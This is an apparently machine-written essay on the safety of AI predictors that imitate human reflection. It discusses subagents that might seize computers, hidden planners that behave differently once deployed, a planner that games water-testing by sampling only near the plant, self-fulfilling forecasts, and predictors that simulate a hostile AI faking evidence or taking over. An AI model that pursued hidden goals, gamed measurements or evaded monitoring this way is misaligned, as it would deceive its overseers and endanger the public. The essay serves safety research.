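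When a preprint of Cohen and Hutter's paper circulated in 2024, one reader agreed with its conclusion but objected that nobody has ever been able to control humanity, so we can't tell from history what people would do if they could. Another reader answered that most people stop wanting more wealth and power at some point. The first reader doubted this, and would have been surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance. The objection matters for long reflection because the machine may have to predict people in situations that nobody has been in.

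Cohen and Hutter call the part of the machine that directs its attention the "subagent". Their main reply depends on what the subagent would believe about its own choices, not on what people would do with power. To choose between the sample records and the review article, the subagent needs a model of what each choice leads to. In the simpler of two possible models, Model N, a choice affects only the rest of the calculation and the accuracy of the resulting prediction. In Model M, a choice also changes the state of a physical computer on Earth, which can affect the world around it.

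Both models fit everything that has happened so far. The subagent's choices have never visibly affected anything outside a calculation while it was running, because engineers build computers to prevent that. Later effects don't matter to a subagent whose only goal is the current prediction. When two models fit the past equally well and one is much simpler, a good learner favours the simpler one. That model doesn't include the option of taking over the laboratory's computers, so the subagent would never consider it.

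Yudkowsky pointed out that thinking always has some physical effect, since electrons move and a hard drive spins. Cohen and Hutter accept that a calculation might make the hardware misbehave in a way that affects the outside world, but they argue that the subagent would have no reason to try this until it had happened once.

Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M is always more complicated, even if the machine already knows about the computer it runs on. One objection is that predicting the researcher requires knowing a lot about the Earth, which includes that computer, so Model M adds no complexity. But the record of a chess game contains every move the players made without showing what would have happened after a different move. Similarly, to compare its options, the subagent would need an extra rule for inserting each possible choice into its model of the Earth, and facts about the Earth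 don't supply that rule.

This argument shows that Model M needs an addition, but not that the addition is large. A machine that has learned from thousands of descriptions of similar machines might need only a short addition to connect its choices to one of them.

A better reason for confidence is that the machine can gain only so much accuracy. If it is well calibrated and gives "no" an 80% chance, its expected squared error is 0.16, so even total control of the world could lower the error by no more than that. If it gave Model M a one-in-a-million chance, the expected gain would be at most 0.00000016. A moment spent on the sample records would probably reduce the expected error by more. Unlike in Pascal's mugging, there is no enormous gain to outweigh the tiny probability.

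The reply works best for a machine that learns from fixed records, makes each prediction separately and can do nothing but calculate until the prediction is finished. It is much weaker for a machine that can search the web, run programs or email the laboratory while it works, because that machine's choices have visible effects outside the calculation, and a model that left them out would fit its experience badly. The reply is also weaker if designers reward average accuracy over many years, because control gained once would then improve many later predictions.

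### Planning inside the imitation

Yudkowsky has also argued that a machine able to simulate a person making plans must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter don't think this makes it dangerous. A planning routine takes in a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of their effects, and it returns a plan. If the machine predicts that the researcher would email the laboratory on the fourth day, nobody has sent that email. The need to predict her doesn't explain why any part of the machine would carry out her plan, let alone a plan of its own.

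A more elaborate worry is that the subagent might have some other goal, predict well throughout training, and pursue that goal only once people rely on it. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subagent's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of whatever part imitates the researcher. Because this takes no intelligence, they argue, training should tend to put the subagent's share of the network to better use. They admit that the argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

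A 2022 post on why a predictor might become a consequentialist led to a similar dispute. The post argued that training doesn't obviously select against a hidden planner, because a hidden planner would behave like a harmless predictor during training. A commenter answered that a machine that predicted perfectly in training and then crashed whenever anyone used it would also get a perfect score, so a perfect score is no special reason to expect a hidden planner. Both points seem right, so good test results are weak evidence for or against a hidden planner.

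### Systems that do more than imitate

Cohen and Hutter's argument covers machines that only imitate. According to *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), all the leading language models are reinforcement learning agents. Developers start with a pure predictor, train it further to earn rewards, and penalise it for straying too far from what the original predictor would have written. The paper shows that this penalty can fail to restrain the model, so the finished model may be unsafe even if the original predictor is safe.

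It is also unclear whether a pure imitator could reproduce two weeks of learning. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that an imitator couldn't, however much text it can take in at once, because it couldn't represent anything close to the way people keep learning.

In a related discussion, one participant imagined training a model on every version of a chess program as it improved from a beginner to a grandmaster with a rating of 2500. The model would then have to keep improving to 3500 without further training. The participant was sure it would fail, and thought that people learn an unfamiliar field over weeks and months by the same kind of process. The other participant expected future imitators to manage both, provided they could play about as many games as the chess program did.

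If imitators can't do this, designers will be tempted to add a separate learning procedure that rewards results. In the sceptic's example, a program learns Pac-Man from players who were kind to the ghosts, but soon stops being kind if it then trains for points. The authority might not need the extra procedure for two weeks of toxicology, because notes might hold most of what the researcher learns. It probably would need it for centuries of reflection, and Cohen and Hutter's argument would then no longer apply.

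### Accurate and partly accurate predictors

A plan inside a prediction has an effect only if somebody acts on it, and the authority intends to. In the 2016 discussion, Taylor said that a very accurate predictor would be safe, while one that was only somewhat accurate might not be. Even a perfect predictor, though, is only as safe as the researcher it predicts. If the researcher would mistakenly write "yes" after two weeks, the predictor gives the authority the same wrong answer it would have received by waiting.

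Taylor worried that a machine which infers the researcher's goal and then plans towards it might be much better at planning than at inferring goals. Suppose the authority asks for a full 100-page programme for introducing the chemical. The researcher wants to keep harmful by-products out of people's water. In her past work she always did this by getting the measured level below the legal limit, so the machine infers that she wants a low measurement.

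Until now, both goals would have led to the same recommendations. But the machine searches through many possible programmes and finds that by-products build up as water moves through the pipes, so readings are lowest near the treatment plant. It returns a thorough, well-argued programme in which inspectors take every sample there. The authority sees excellent results, while people at the far end of the pipes drink water that contains more by-products than the samples show.

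A worse planner with the same mistaken idea would do less damage, because its programme would probably look like her old ones. Suppose the two goals agree about 990 of 1,000 possible programmes and disagree about the other ten, which lower the reading without protecting anyone. A test on randomly chosen programmes would show 99% agreement, and a machine that picked at random would choose one of those ten only 1% of the time. But a machine that picked the programme with the lowest reading might choose one of them every time, because those ten may have the lowest readings of all.

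The harm also depends on how much the authority asks for. A one-word prediction can only be right or wrong, and the authority would know what it was risking. With a long plan, a misjudged goal can cause harm in many more ways, and the people reading the plan may not know enough to notice.

Taylor's extreme example was a system that contains a planner with its own goals and predicts correctly except when a wrong prediction would serve those goals. Its average accuracy could be excellent, so a high average isn't enough to call a predictor "very accurate". It has to be accurate on the questions where an error would do the most harm. Taylor expected the kind of learned predictor under discussion to be both accurate and safe with enough computing power, but she was concerned about what it would do with a realistic amount.

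Cohen and Hutter discuss a related argument by the AI researcher David Krueger that a machine might learn to predict the best possible way to achieve something, because this is often simpler to describe than the way a person would do it. They reply that a machine clever enough to find such plans should also learn that people don't make them. In the water example, the researcher has never proposed testing only near the plant, so a machine rewarded in training for predicting what she would write should give that programme a very low probability, even if it had misjudged her goal.

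This reply is strong for two weeks of reflection, because people can record what researchers propose after that time, but there are no records of a thousand years of thought. A strange conclusion might be a mistake or wisdom, and the machine would have little basis for telling which, except its estimate of what the person wanted.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, are more optimistic about imperfect predictors. They propose a machine that learns from a fixed set of data to estimate how likely statements about the world are, and whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. They consider harms that a single wrong answer is unlikely to cause, such as a disaster that happens only if the machine underestimates the danger at many separate safety checks. Random errors would hardly ever produce all of those underestimates.

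Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their level of error, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that the real values are small, but they have no measurements of either.

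Taylor's example shows how errors could line up without an unlikely coincidence, because one mistaken belief about the researcher's goal would skew every page of the plan in the same direction. The theorem's standard for safety is the best set of conclusions that the machine's data and starting assumptions support, which can be wrong. The theorem therefore doesn't protect against data that support the wrong goal.

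### Predictions that change what they predict

The 2022 post gives the example of a machine that has to predict what a camera will record. The machine could be perfectly accurate by seizing the camera and feeding it a blank signal forever. But a machine can also influence a result without taking control of anything, as long as somebody reads its predictions.

Suppose the authority shows the researcher a forecast on the first day. If she sees a 60% chance of "no", she writes "no" 60% of the time, as she would have without a forecast. If she sees 90%, she becomes more suspicious of the chemical and writes "no" 90% of the time. If she sees 2%, she assumes there is a good reason for the forecast, looks less carefully and writes "no" 2% of the time.

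All three forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but their expected squared errors are 0.24, 0.09 and 0.0196. A machine that chose its forecast to minimize this error would therefore choose 2%, whether or not the chemical was safe, and the authority would almost certainly approve the chemical.

A commenter on the post used some mathematics to argue that ordinary training doesn't produce such a machine. Let m be the predictor now in use. Its forecasts affect the world, so the questions y and results x follow a distribution P_m that depends on m. Designers collect these data and train a new predictor μ to make its average error as small as possible:

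L_m(μ) = E[L(μ(y), x)], where x and y follow P_m.

The dangerous thing to minimise would be L_μ(μ), a predictor's error in the world that its own forecasts create. That would favour the 2% forecast. But training takes the data as given and never credits μ with changing them. According to the commenter, it favours predictors for which the following quantity is small:

L*(μ) = L_μ(μ) − min_m L_μ(m).

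This measure compares a predictor's error in its own world with L*, the error of the best possible predictor in that same world. In the example, L* is zero for all three forecasts, because once the researcher has seen one of them, no other number would predict her better. Training therefore doesn't favor 2% over 60%.

The post's author didn't find L* reassuring. A machine that made the world completely unpredictable would also have an L* close to zero, since no rival could do better. The commenter answered that training would never produce such a machine. As long as some pattern remained, training would reward the predictor for learning it, but not for making the world less predictable.

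This seems a good answer about what training rewards. But the author mainly worried that a very capable machine, trained only on old data, might work out how to influence events the first time it had the chance. The formula can't rule that out, because it doesn't describe how a machine will use its abilities in situations that training didn't include.

Forecasts can also drift when the machine has no goal. Suppose a forecast of 58% reassures the researcher enough that she writes "no" only 55% of the time. The next version of the machine learns to forecast 55%, which lowers her chance of writing "no" to 50%. After enough rounds, the forecasts could fall to 2%.

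One remedy is to have the machine predict what would happen if it gave no forecast. This doesn't suit every question. For example, if the question is what the authority will do next year, the machine would be predicting the actions of people who know it gave no forecast, and knowing this might change what they do.

Asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast suits the prediction of long reflection much better, because the question is already about what the researcher would write if she had two weeks and saw no forecast. If she never does the work, no forecast can influence what she writes. Forecasts can still influence the training data if the people who supply the real two-week verdicts see any of them.

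Bengio and colleagues also keep the effects of a published forecast out of training. When several forecasts would each come true if published, a separate program chooses between them by explicit rules. The authority could require this program to publish the forecast closest to what the researcher would have done unprompted. Somebody still has to choose the rule, but people can at least inspect and argue about it.

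### When the shortcut depends on the values

Imitating people exactly may not give an efficient way to compute where long reflection would lead them. A prediction that uses less computation has to leave out some details, and which details it can safely leave out may depend on the values that the reflection was supposed to find. A commenter in an online discussion of AI goals raised this problem and called it "value-laden prediction".

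Suppose the machine can examine only one more issue, either the chemical's cost or its effect on fish downstream. It estimates a 50% chance that the researcher would take the cost seriously and, if she did, a 20% chance that her verdict would change, so the cost has a 10% chance of changing her verdict. For the fish, the estimates are 5% and 90%, which gives 4.5%, so the machine examines the cost.

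But the 5% is a guess about what she would come to care about, and a day of reading about rivers might have changed her mind. If the true figure is 50%, the fish have a 45% chance of changing the verdict, more than four times the chance for cost. The machine won't detect the mistake, because it skipped the calculation that would have revealed it.

For two-week questions, the authority can remedy this by making the machine use some of its computation on issues that look unimportant, and by comparing its predictions with the verdicts of people who actually reflected for two weeks. The comparison would show whether people often came to care about things the machine had treated as unimportant. Nobody could make this comparison for a reflection lasting centuries, which would also give people's values the most time to change.

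Everyone can agree on whether a prediction was right when the reflection ends in a yes-or-no verdict. But if it ends in a whole moral outlook, such as the utility function U in Christiano's construction, no prediction will match it exactly, and somebody has to decide which differences are small. A prediction of U that was right about people and wrong about animals would be nearly perfect by some values and disastrous by others, and how to weigh such errors is one of the questions the reflection was meant to settle.

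The commenter's best guess at a workable long reflection was a civilisation that exists only in stories written by a language model. The stories would be detailed enough for the characters to make their own decisions, and the model would learn from them what to write about next. The commenter thought the main difficulty was finding a model that hadn't already distorted human values, which is why earlier versions of the idea relied on exact imitation or brain emulation.

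Following the person's steps reduces the problem, because the simulated researcher herself decides what to skip. If she would spend a day reading about rivers, that day appears in the notebook. But if the model covers the day in one line, such as "read about rivers, nothing relevant", it could leave out a paragraph that would have changed her mind.

### Do readable steps make prediction safer?

If the machine had predicted the water programme through a notebook, the decision to test only near the plant would have appeared in its pages, and another toxicologist could have objected to it. Short steps also give a machine less room to make long plans of its own. So readable steps are most useful against the danger in Taylor's example, where a machine plans competently towards the wrong goal.

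Reading the notebook doesn't help with every danger. A reader can see what it contains but may not notice what it omits, such as the day by the river. Each step can be plausible while a small bias adds up over thousands of them. If showing the researcher a forecast would change her verdict, the notebook may describe the changed verdict accurately without showing that the forecast caused it.

The steps are also useful only if they really lead to the answer. Bengio and colleagues want to ensure this by building the prediction out of written statements. One component proposes relevant statements, and the predictor estimates how likely they are and what follows from them. Suppose it gives a 70% chance that the second study used contaminated samples, and gives "no" a 95% chance if the samples were contaminated and 30% if they were clean. The chance of "no" is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 75.5%.

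If the machine instead reported 20%, its figures would contradict one another and training would penalise it. At least one of the other stated probabilities would have to change to make 20% consistent, and people could check some of those against the evidence. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might also contain beliefs that it can't express in words, which this method would miss. An important part of their design is the step that separates established facts from things people have merely claimed, but they only list requirements for it and don't give a finished method.

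The written reasoning of existing models reflects only part of the computation behind it. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, reasoning models often failed to mention information that had changed their answers. But other research suggests that written steps are more informative when a problem is too hard to solve without them. Two weeks of toxicology work is still far too hard for a model to do in a single pass, which is a reason to expect the researcher's notebook to be fairly informative. That reason gets weaker as models such as GPT-6 Astra do more without writing anything down.

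Someone also has to read the steps. At five pages a day, the researcher's fortnight of work would fill about 50 pages, which a colleague could check in an afternoon. A century of daily work would fill 182,500 pages, which would take one person about three years to read full-time at two minutes a page. Checking a random 1% of the pages would take about 60 hours, but if everything depended on a single page, the check would have a 99% chance of missing it. The authority could have other machines read the rest, but it would then need a reason to trust those machines.

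## What if the predicted future contains other AI systems?

AI systems can also appear in the predicted future. Suppose the water authority asks what its researcher would conclude about a very hard question after thirty years of thought. This could mean what she will actually write thirty years from now, in a world that may be full of powerful AI systems. Or it could mean what she would write after thirty years in an imaginary quiet office where nobody manipulates her and no dangerous machine ever appears.

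After two weeks, she would probably reach much the same verdict in the real world as in the office, but after thirty years the two verdicts could be completely different. An accurate prediction of the real future could then badly mislead an authority that wanted to know what she would think in the office.

### A post from 2050

John Wentworth makes this argument about his own research. People had suggested asking a language model for one of his posts from the year 2050, so they could read decades of future work today. The post would be worth reading only if it contained ideas nobody has had yet, so the model would have to go far beyond its training text.

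A model that can predict what Wentworth will post in 2050 can probably also work out what else will happen before then. If it expects an AI system to take over the world by 2050, its best guess at a post under his name may be something that system wrote while pretending to be him, to influence readers. This prediction could be correct, and the model could make it without having hostile goals of its own. Wentworth concludes that the model has to generalise far enough to be useful but not so far that it predicts such a system. He doesn't know how much room there is between those two limits.

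He contrasts this with simulating researchers in a stable environment, ideally by emulating their brains. No AI takes over there, because the builders decide what the environment contains. Following the researchers' steps alone wouldn't prevent a takeover. If a model wrote the toxicologist's notebook day by day through the real future, that would also be a simulated prediction, but at some point a hostile AI system might start writing the entries.

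### Conditioning and counterfactuals

One commenter asked why people couldn't just describe the safe environment in the prompt, by requesting a post from someone who has worked there for thirty years. Wentworth replied that a prompt only makes the model condition on some text, which means predicting what would come next given the situations in which that text might appear. A counterfactual instead involves changing something about the world and predicting what would follow.

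For example, suppose the water authority closes its river intake whenever the river floods. Someone who hears that the intake is closed should suspect a flood, but someone who closes it by hand as a test has no reason to expect the river to rise.

If a document begins "After thirty years in an office without AI, she concluded", it is probably fiction or a thought experiment, because every text the model has seen comes from the real world. The model would therefore predict what a present-day author imagines she would conclude. Wentworth thought changing the model's internal picture of the world might work better. Researchers had already made simpler changes of this kind, but he doubted their methods could handle a whole world in which no AI takes over.

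For a question that takes two weeks to answer, the authority could set up a real office without AI. If 100 toxicologists each spent their two weeks there, a model could learn from the records of their work.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how people could safely use a very capable predictor. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a set of cameras will show, where the cameras stand for the process that collects the model's training text. People can condition the model only on what the cameras might show. For example, they can specify that no newspaper reports a dangerous AI, but not that no dangerous AI exists.

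Hubinger and colleagues also suspected that the models of the time didn't predict the future. One version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 often judged a newspaper article genuine if it was dated before 2022 but fake if the same article was dated later. If asked for a post from 2050, such a model might write what someone today would write to fake one. This would avoid predicting the output of future AI systems, but it would also provide no future research. Labelling training text with its true date and source might help, though it could also bring back the danger Wentworth describes.

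### Measuring the problem in bits

Wentworth uses bits to measure how much a prediction has to improve on the expected future. Each bit halves the number of possibilities. If the model gives humanity a 1-in-32 chance of surviving the arrival of powerful AI, selecting a future in which humanity survives takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits. If the chance is one in a million, it takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits.

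When the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is very small, most futures without one may have strange explanations, such as a nuclear war, an asteroid or an intervention by aliens. Hardly any would have researchers working peacefully in their offices. Even if people could make the model assume that no AI takes over, they would still have to specify many details of the world they wanted. Wentworth therefore thinks that imitating researchers can provide only a few bits, and helps mainly when humanity is already close to solving the problem.

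A commenter objected that conditioning on something unlikely doesn't necessarily make prediction hard. If rain and sunshine are equally likely each day, a particular sequence of weather over 20 days has a probability of about one in a million but would be unremarkable. People could even condition on weather that affected turnout in important districts and helped elect politicians who would regulate AI strictly. The commenter admitted that the model might then treat the weather as evidence that an AI was controlling it.

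Another commenter described ten coins lying on a table, all heads up. Chance would produce this only once in 1,024 times, so someone probably arranged them. Even if the probability that someone would arrange them this way was only 1% beforehand, seeing the coins raises that probability to about 91%.

Hubinger and colleagues make a similar argument about AI. Let a be the probability the model assigns to a hostile superintelligent AI already existing, and let c be the probability of the condition if no such AI exists. If such an AI could fake anything people might ask the model to assume, then the probability that it faked the condition, given that the condition is observed, is a/(a + (1 − a)c). The table uses a = 1 in 1,000 as an illustration.

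| Probability of the condition without a hostile AI | Bits | Probability that a hostile AI is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 32 | 5 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 51% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 20 | 99.9% |

Conditions much less likely than the hostile AI are therefore dangerous. However, the calculation assumes that the AI knows which condition to fake. Hubinger and colleagues note that the danger is smaller if it doesn't. If the AI had to guess which of a million weather sequences people would choose, it would do no better than chance, and the probability that it was responsible would stay at 0.1%.

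The weather objection is therefore right that the number of bits doesn't determine the danger. But people mostly want to ask for things like a solution to a famous problem, and a hostile AI could easily guess that.

### Can people avoid predicting an AI?

The better the work people ask for, the more likely the model is to predict that an AI produced it. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players of such a game were most likely human, but by 2022 at least one was almost certainly a program. Similarly, once machines are better at toxicology than people, asking for an outstanding report could make the model predict a machine's work instead of a human researcher's.

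This can be dangerous even if the model isn't superintelligent. Similarly, nobody should trust a human adviser who tried their best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. The method also becomes less safe as hostile AI systems become more likely, which is when people need it most.

Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies, such as asking the model to assume that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips, or even that a nuclear war has set civilisation back but left enough researchers alive to continue. For this to work, these events would have to be more likely than a hostile AI that already exists and is faking the evidence.

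Training only on older text would lower that risk, because a hostile AI was less likely to exist when that text was written. But a model trained on nothing from the past five years would poorly predict a toxicologist who reads new studies. A model might also assign some probability to its data coming from a simulation run by a future AI, and using older text wouldn't remove that possibility.

People could also ask the model to assume that developers have built their AI systems safely, though they would need some idea of what a safe method looks like. Or they could accept only proofs that a computer can check, but that would rule out almost all useful answers, including a recommendation about drinking water.

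The most practical suggestion may be to ask for less. People could try increasingly unlikely requests and stop when the answers no longer improve. Hubinger and colleagues hope that careful conditioning could safely produce what a group of very capable people might achieve in, say, five years under ideal conditions. That would easily cover the researcher's two weeks, but not centuries of moral reflection.

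### Do short horizons help?

Suppose the model assigns a 3% probability to an AI takeover each year. The probability is then about 60% over thirty years, but only about 0.1% over two weeks. Predicting the near future is therefore much safer, as long as people don't ask for anything extraordinary. If they ask for thirty years of progress by the end of the month, the model should assign a higher probability to the work not being human. A toxicologist's verdict after two weeks avoids both problems, because the time is short and the result is ordinary.

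For longer projects, people could divide the work into many short predictions and run them separately. If each has an independent 1% chance of predicting a hostile AI, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 will do so. The total risk may be smaller if the predictions are closely related. For example, if the model already has information about whether hostile AI systems are common, the predictions may be either all safe or all unsafe.

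Hubinger and colleagues warn against feeding the result of one prediction into the next. A year's worth of research is less plausible as human work if it appears overnight, so each round makes a human author less likely. Kosoy's repeated day, which keeps the date from reaching 2050, has the same problem. After 3,650 repetitions, the simulated researcher would wake up on the same date to ten years of notes, which no human would have had time to write. The model could correctly infer that an AI system had written them, and might then predict what an AI system would write next.

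Training on people who continue a stranger's notebook would make this less suspicious, because the data would then include people receiving long notes they hadn't written. But it would have no examples of people receiving centuries of notes.

### Machine-written text

Even during a real fortnight, the toxicologist might now use other AI systems, for instance by asking a chatbot to summarise a study or check her statistics. If the authority wants her unaided judgment, it has to say so and train the predictor on people who worked without such help.

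In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined more than five million web pages collected between 2019 and 2026. They estimate that about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited by August 2026, compared with almost none before 2022. Since January 2025 the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, such as those of major institutions and internet platforms, and 27.5% on the least connected ones. The estimates include pages where a person did the thinking and AI only revised the wording, so they don't show how often AI reached the conclusions.

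Hubinger and colleagues expected that more machine-written text would make models more likely to predict an AI author. When they asked a GPT-3.5 model to write an article about the future of AI, the article ended with a sentence crediting "an AI writer", although the model's extra training may have encouraged this.

Developers could try to remove machine-written text from the training data. But if 24% of a billion pages contained it and a filter caught 95% of those pages, 12 million would remain. A model could still learn from them that AI systems write some of what it has to predict. Even a perfect filter wouldn't be enough if a hostile AI could persuade people to write text that served its goals.

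Training text about AI may also affect how a model behaves when it predicts an AI system. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. More text about bad behaviour made the models behave worse, while more text about good behaviour reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Further training weakened these effects but did not eliminate them. This gives some support to the idea of raising the probability a model assigns to safe AI systems, though these models are small and the experiment did not test predictions of the future.

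### Models that do more than predict

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who led the 2023 work, argues that training only on prediction still seems to produce predictors and not agents with their own goals, even in much larger models. He puts the risk from that stage of training at 1–5%, down from his earlier estimate of 5–10%. But he still thinks that as models become more capable, the characters they predict will change, and misaligned characters will get better at hiding their intentions.

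A commenter replied that the training data contain no text by a superintelligent AI, so a model that tried to predict one would produce something like a science-fiction story about a genius rather than a superintelligent plan. Hubinger agreed that predicting a real superintelligence would require a lot of optimisation, but he expects developers to apply a lot, and thinks the change will be gradual. If the commenter is right, there is a limit to how clever the predicted text can be, but it could still be dishonest, because a model can write a deceptive report without being superintelligent.

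Hubinger worries most about a later stage, in which developers reward models for achieving long-term results in the real world. A model that learns to run a profitable business, for instance, may also learn to acquire resources and influence. Hubinger had earlier estimated a 20–25% chance that enough training of this kind would be catastrophic. In 2025 he thought developers had done little such training but were clearly moving towards it.

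Further training can also change which character a model plays. This can happen even when each training example looks harmless, according to Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who led the 2018 study of slow judgments. Evans guesses that most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour in models works through such characters.

The AI system that ends up in the prediction may therefore be the model itself. When asked to write the toxicologist's notebook, it might describe what its usual assistant character would do in her place. The authority could check for this using questions that toxicologists have already answered without AI, by asking the model both to predict a toxicologist's verdict and to give its own. If its wrong predictions matched its own verdicts much more often than they matched other toxicologists' verdicts, it would probably be putting its own opinions in the notebook.
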